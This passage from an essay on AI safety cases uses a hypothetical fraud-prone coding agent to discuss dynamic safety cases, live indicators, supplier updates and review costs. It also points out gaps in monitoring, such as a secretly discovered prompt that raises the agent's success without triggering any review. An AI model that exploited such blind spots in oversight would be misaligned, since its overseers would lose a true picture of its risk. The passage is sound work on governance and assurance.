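Other researchers want the safety case itself to change continuously. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". One reason it gives is that steps outside the AI system can also become easier, and a developer wouldn't discover this by testing its model. In TillCo's case, criminals might find a quicker way to move stolen money, which would make the fraud team's one-in-ten estimate too low.

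The most detailed proposal is the *dynamic safety case* of Cârlan and colleagues. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a partly automated system revises the safety case over time and connects the case's claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. TillCo's indicators could include the share of planted flaws that its checks catch each week and the number of changes each reviewer handles. If an indicator moved outside its agreed range, the system would mark the affected claim as unsupported.

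Tracking indicators would catch a gradual decline much sooner than a review every six months. But indicators work best for things that happen often, and a $10 million theft is rare. They also don't register a flaw that nobody has found. TillCo's planted flaws are more informative because they produce failures it can count.

Automated updates also make it easier for a company to have a current safety case that nobody there understands. Barrett and colleagues warn that documents written with AI can look coherent even when no human understands them, and that the pressure to move fast reduces scrutiny. Their tests of the decision-maker's understanding are meant to expose this. In one, an expert announces that the supplier has updated the model mid-deployment, and the decision-maker has to predict which claims would weaken or collapse. They haven't tried the tests yet.

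### Does the boundary move too fast?

A critic could object that TillCo's list of versions and limits suits an older kind of engineering. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give the grounds for this objection in a 2026 paper. Engineers freeze an aircraft's software after certification, but an AI system keeps changing through retraining, new data, new tools and unannounced supplier updates, so it may have changed by the time reviewers finish assessing it. People also discover some of a model's abilities only after training.

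Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and built a set of reusable templates, each of which combines a type of claim with suitable arguments and evidence. Every completed template must state which events require the developer to validate the system again. Their template for changing systems has the main claim "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and it still calls for control boundaries, with version numbers. Each version of the claim has a fixed boundary, and an update leads to a new version.

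TillCo's claim likewise commits the company to stop relying on it if the agent changes before June, rather than predicting that the agent will stay the same. Barrett and colleagues interpret RobotCorp's three months similarly, as a period in which the company keeps the claim up to date. They note that two vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, impose the same kind of duty when a system is modified.

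A company that can't make its supplier announce changes has weaker options. It can run a fixed set of prompts every day and look for differences in the answers, though this would miss a change that affected only rare situations. It can also rely more on protections that don't depend on the model, such as the bank's daily limit, which works equally well whether the model is version 4.2 or an unannounced version 4.3.

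The objection is strongest for abilities that people discover in an unchanged system. Suppose someone finds a prompt that raises the agent's success rate to 20%. The model, tools and permissions are the same, so none of the conditions about the configuration would force a review, yet the claim no longer has enough support. If the discovery becomes public, TillCo's condition about outside knowledge covers it. If the person keeps it secret, only the monthly trials might reveal it, and only if they include a similar prompt. A dated list of conditions can't solve this problem, but a claim without a boundary would be just as wrong and harder to correct.

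A fixed boundary is a simplification. TillCo's agent changes slightly every day as its memory fills up. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term *felicitous falsehoods* for simplifications that are false but "true enough" to help people understand something. They want safety cases to list such simplifications and check whether each is true enough for the decision. "The agent stays the same between reviews" belongs on TillCo's list. It is probably true enough if the memory deletes notes after 30 days, but probably not if it keeps everything.

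One argument suggested in the template for changing systems, that the new version shows "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the old one, can miss large increases in risk. If the old agent succeeded in 9 of 300 trials and the new one in 18, the success rate would have doubled, but the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A series of updates could each pass this test while the agent became steadily more dangerous. The new agent's 18 successes would, however, exceed TillCo's fixed limit of 13, which is based on what the claim allows rather than on the previous version's results.

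Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the developer has to show that any increase in risk is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand. They apply it to a government system in which an AI model replaces one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers gave inconsistent scores in 3.0% of cases, compared with 2.8% for a human and the AI, a difference of less than half a bid. This reasonably supports saying that the AI is not much worse, but not that it is better. The main claim also doesn't identify the model, GPT-4o, or its version. By the paper's own reasoning about suppliers, it should, because the government could learn little about a replacement model from these figures.

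### What frequent review costs

At most 10% of the 112 studies connect their claims to monitoring and management after deployment. The work involved may be part of the reason. The external review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months for a single round of comments. If TillCo's supplier updated its model every month and each update required a review of that size, TillCo would need four full-time reviewers for one agent.

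Four person-months is a rough guide at best. A team already familiar with the system could check an update faster, but a full review might need several rounds, with replies from the developer in between. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* leaves open how many rounds a review would take and whether it could fit a commercial schedule.

Writing the case also takes time. Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks on a project that included the RobotCorp example and still had evidence to gather at the end. At that pace, a company would need about three months to write a case, which is as long as the case lasts.

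TillCo could save money by reviewing only the parts of the case that a change affects. For a new version of the model, it could repeat the 300 trials and the tests with planted flaws, but keep the existing argument about the bank's limit. For a higher bank limit, it could redo that argument without repeating the trials and tests. A change that affects several parts, such as permission to merge code, would need a new case. This approach only works if the case records which evidence each claim depends on, and if someone other than the team that wants the update decides how large the change is. TillCo should also limit how many small changes it accepts before a full review, because ten minor additions to the agent's tools could matter more than one new model.

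Frequent reviews can also make a system less safe. If version 4.3 fixes a security hole in version 4.2 and TillCo needs three weeks to approve it, its engineers will use a version with a known hole for those three weeks. TillCo could let the new version suggest code immediately and give it permission to submit changes only after the tests. The engineers would work more slowly for three weeks, and TillCo should include that slowdown when it estimates what the agent is worth.
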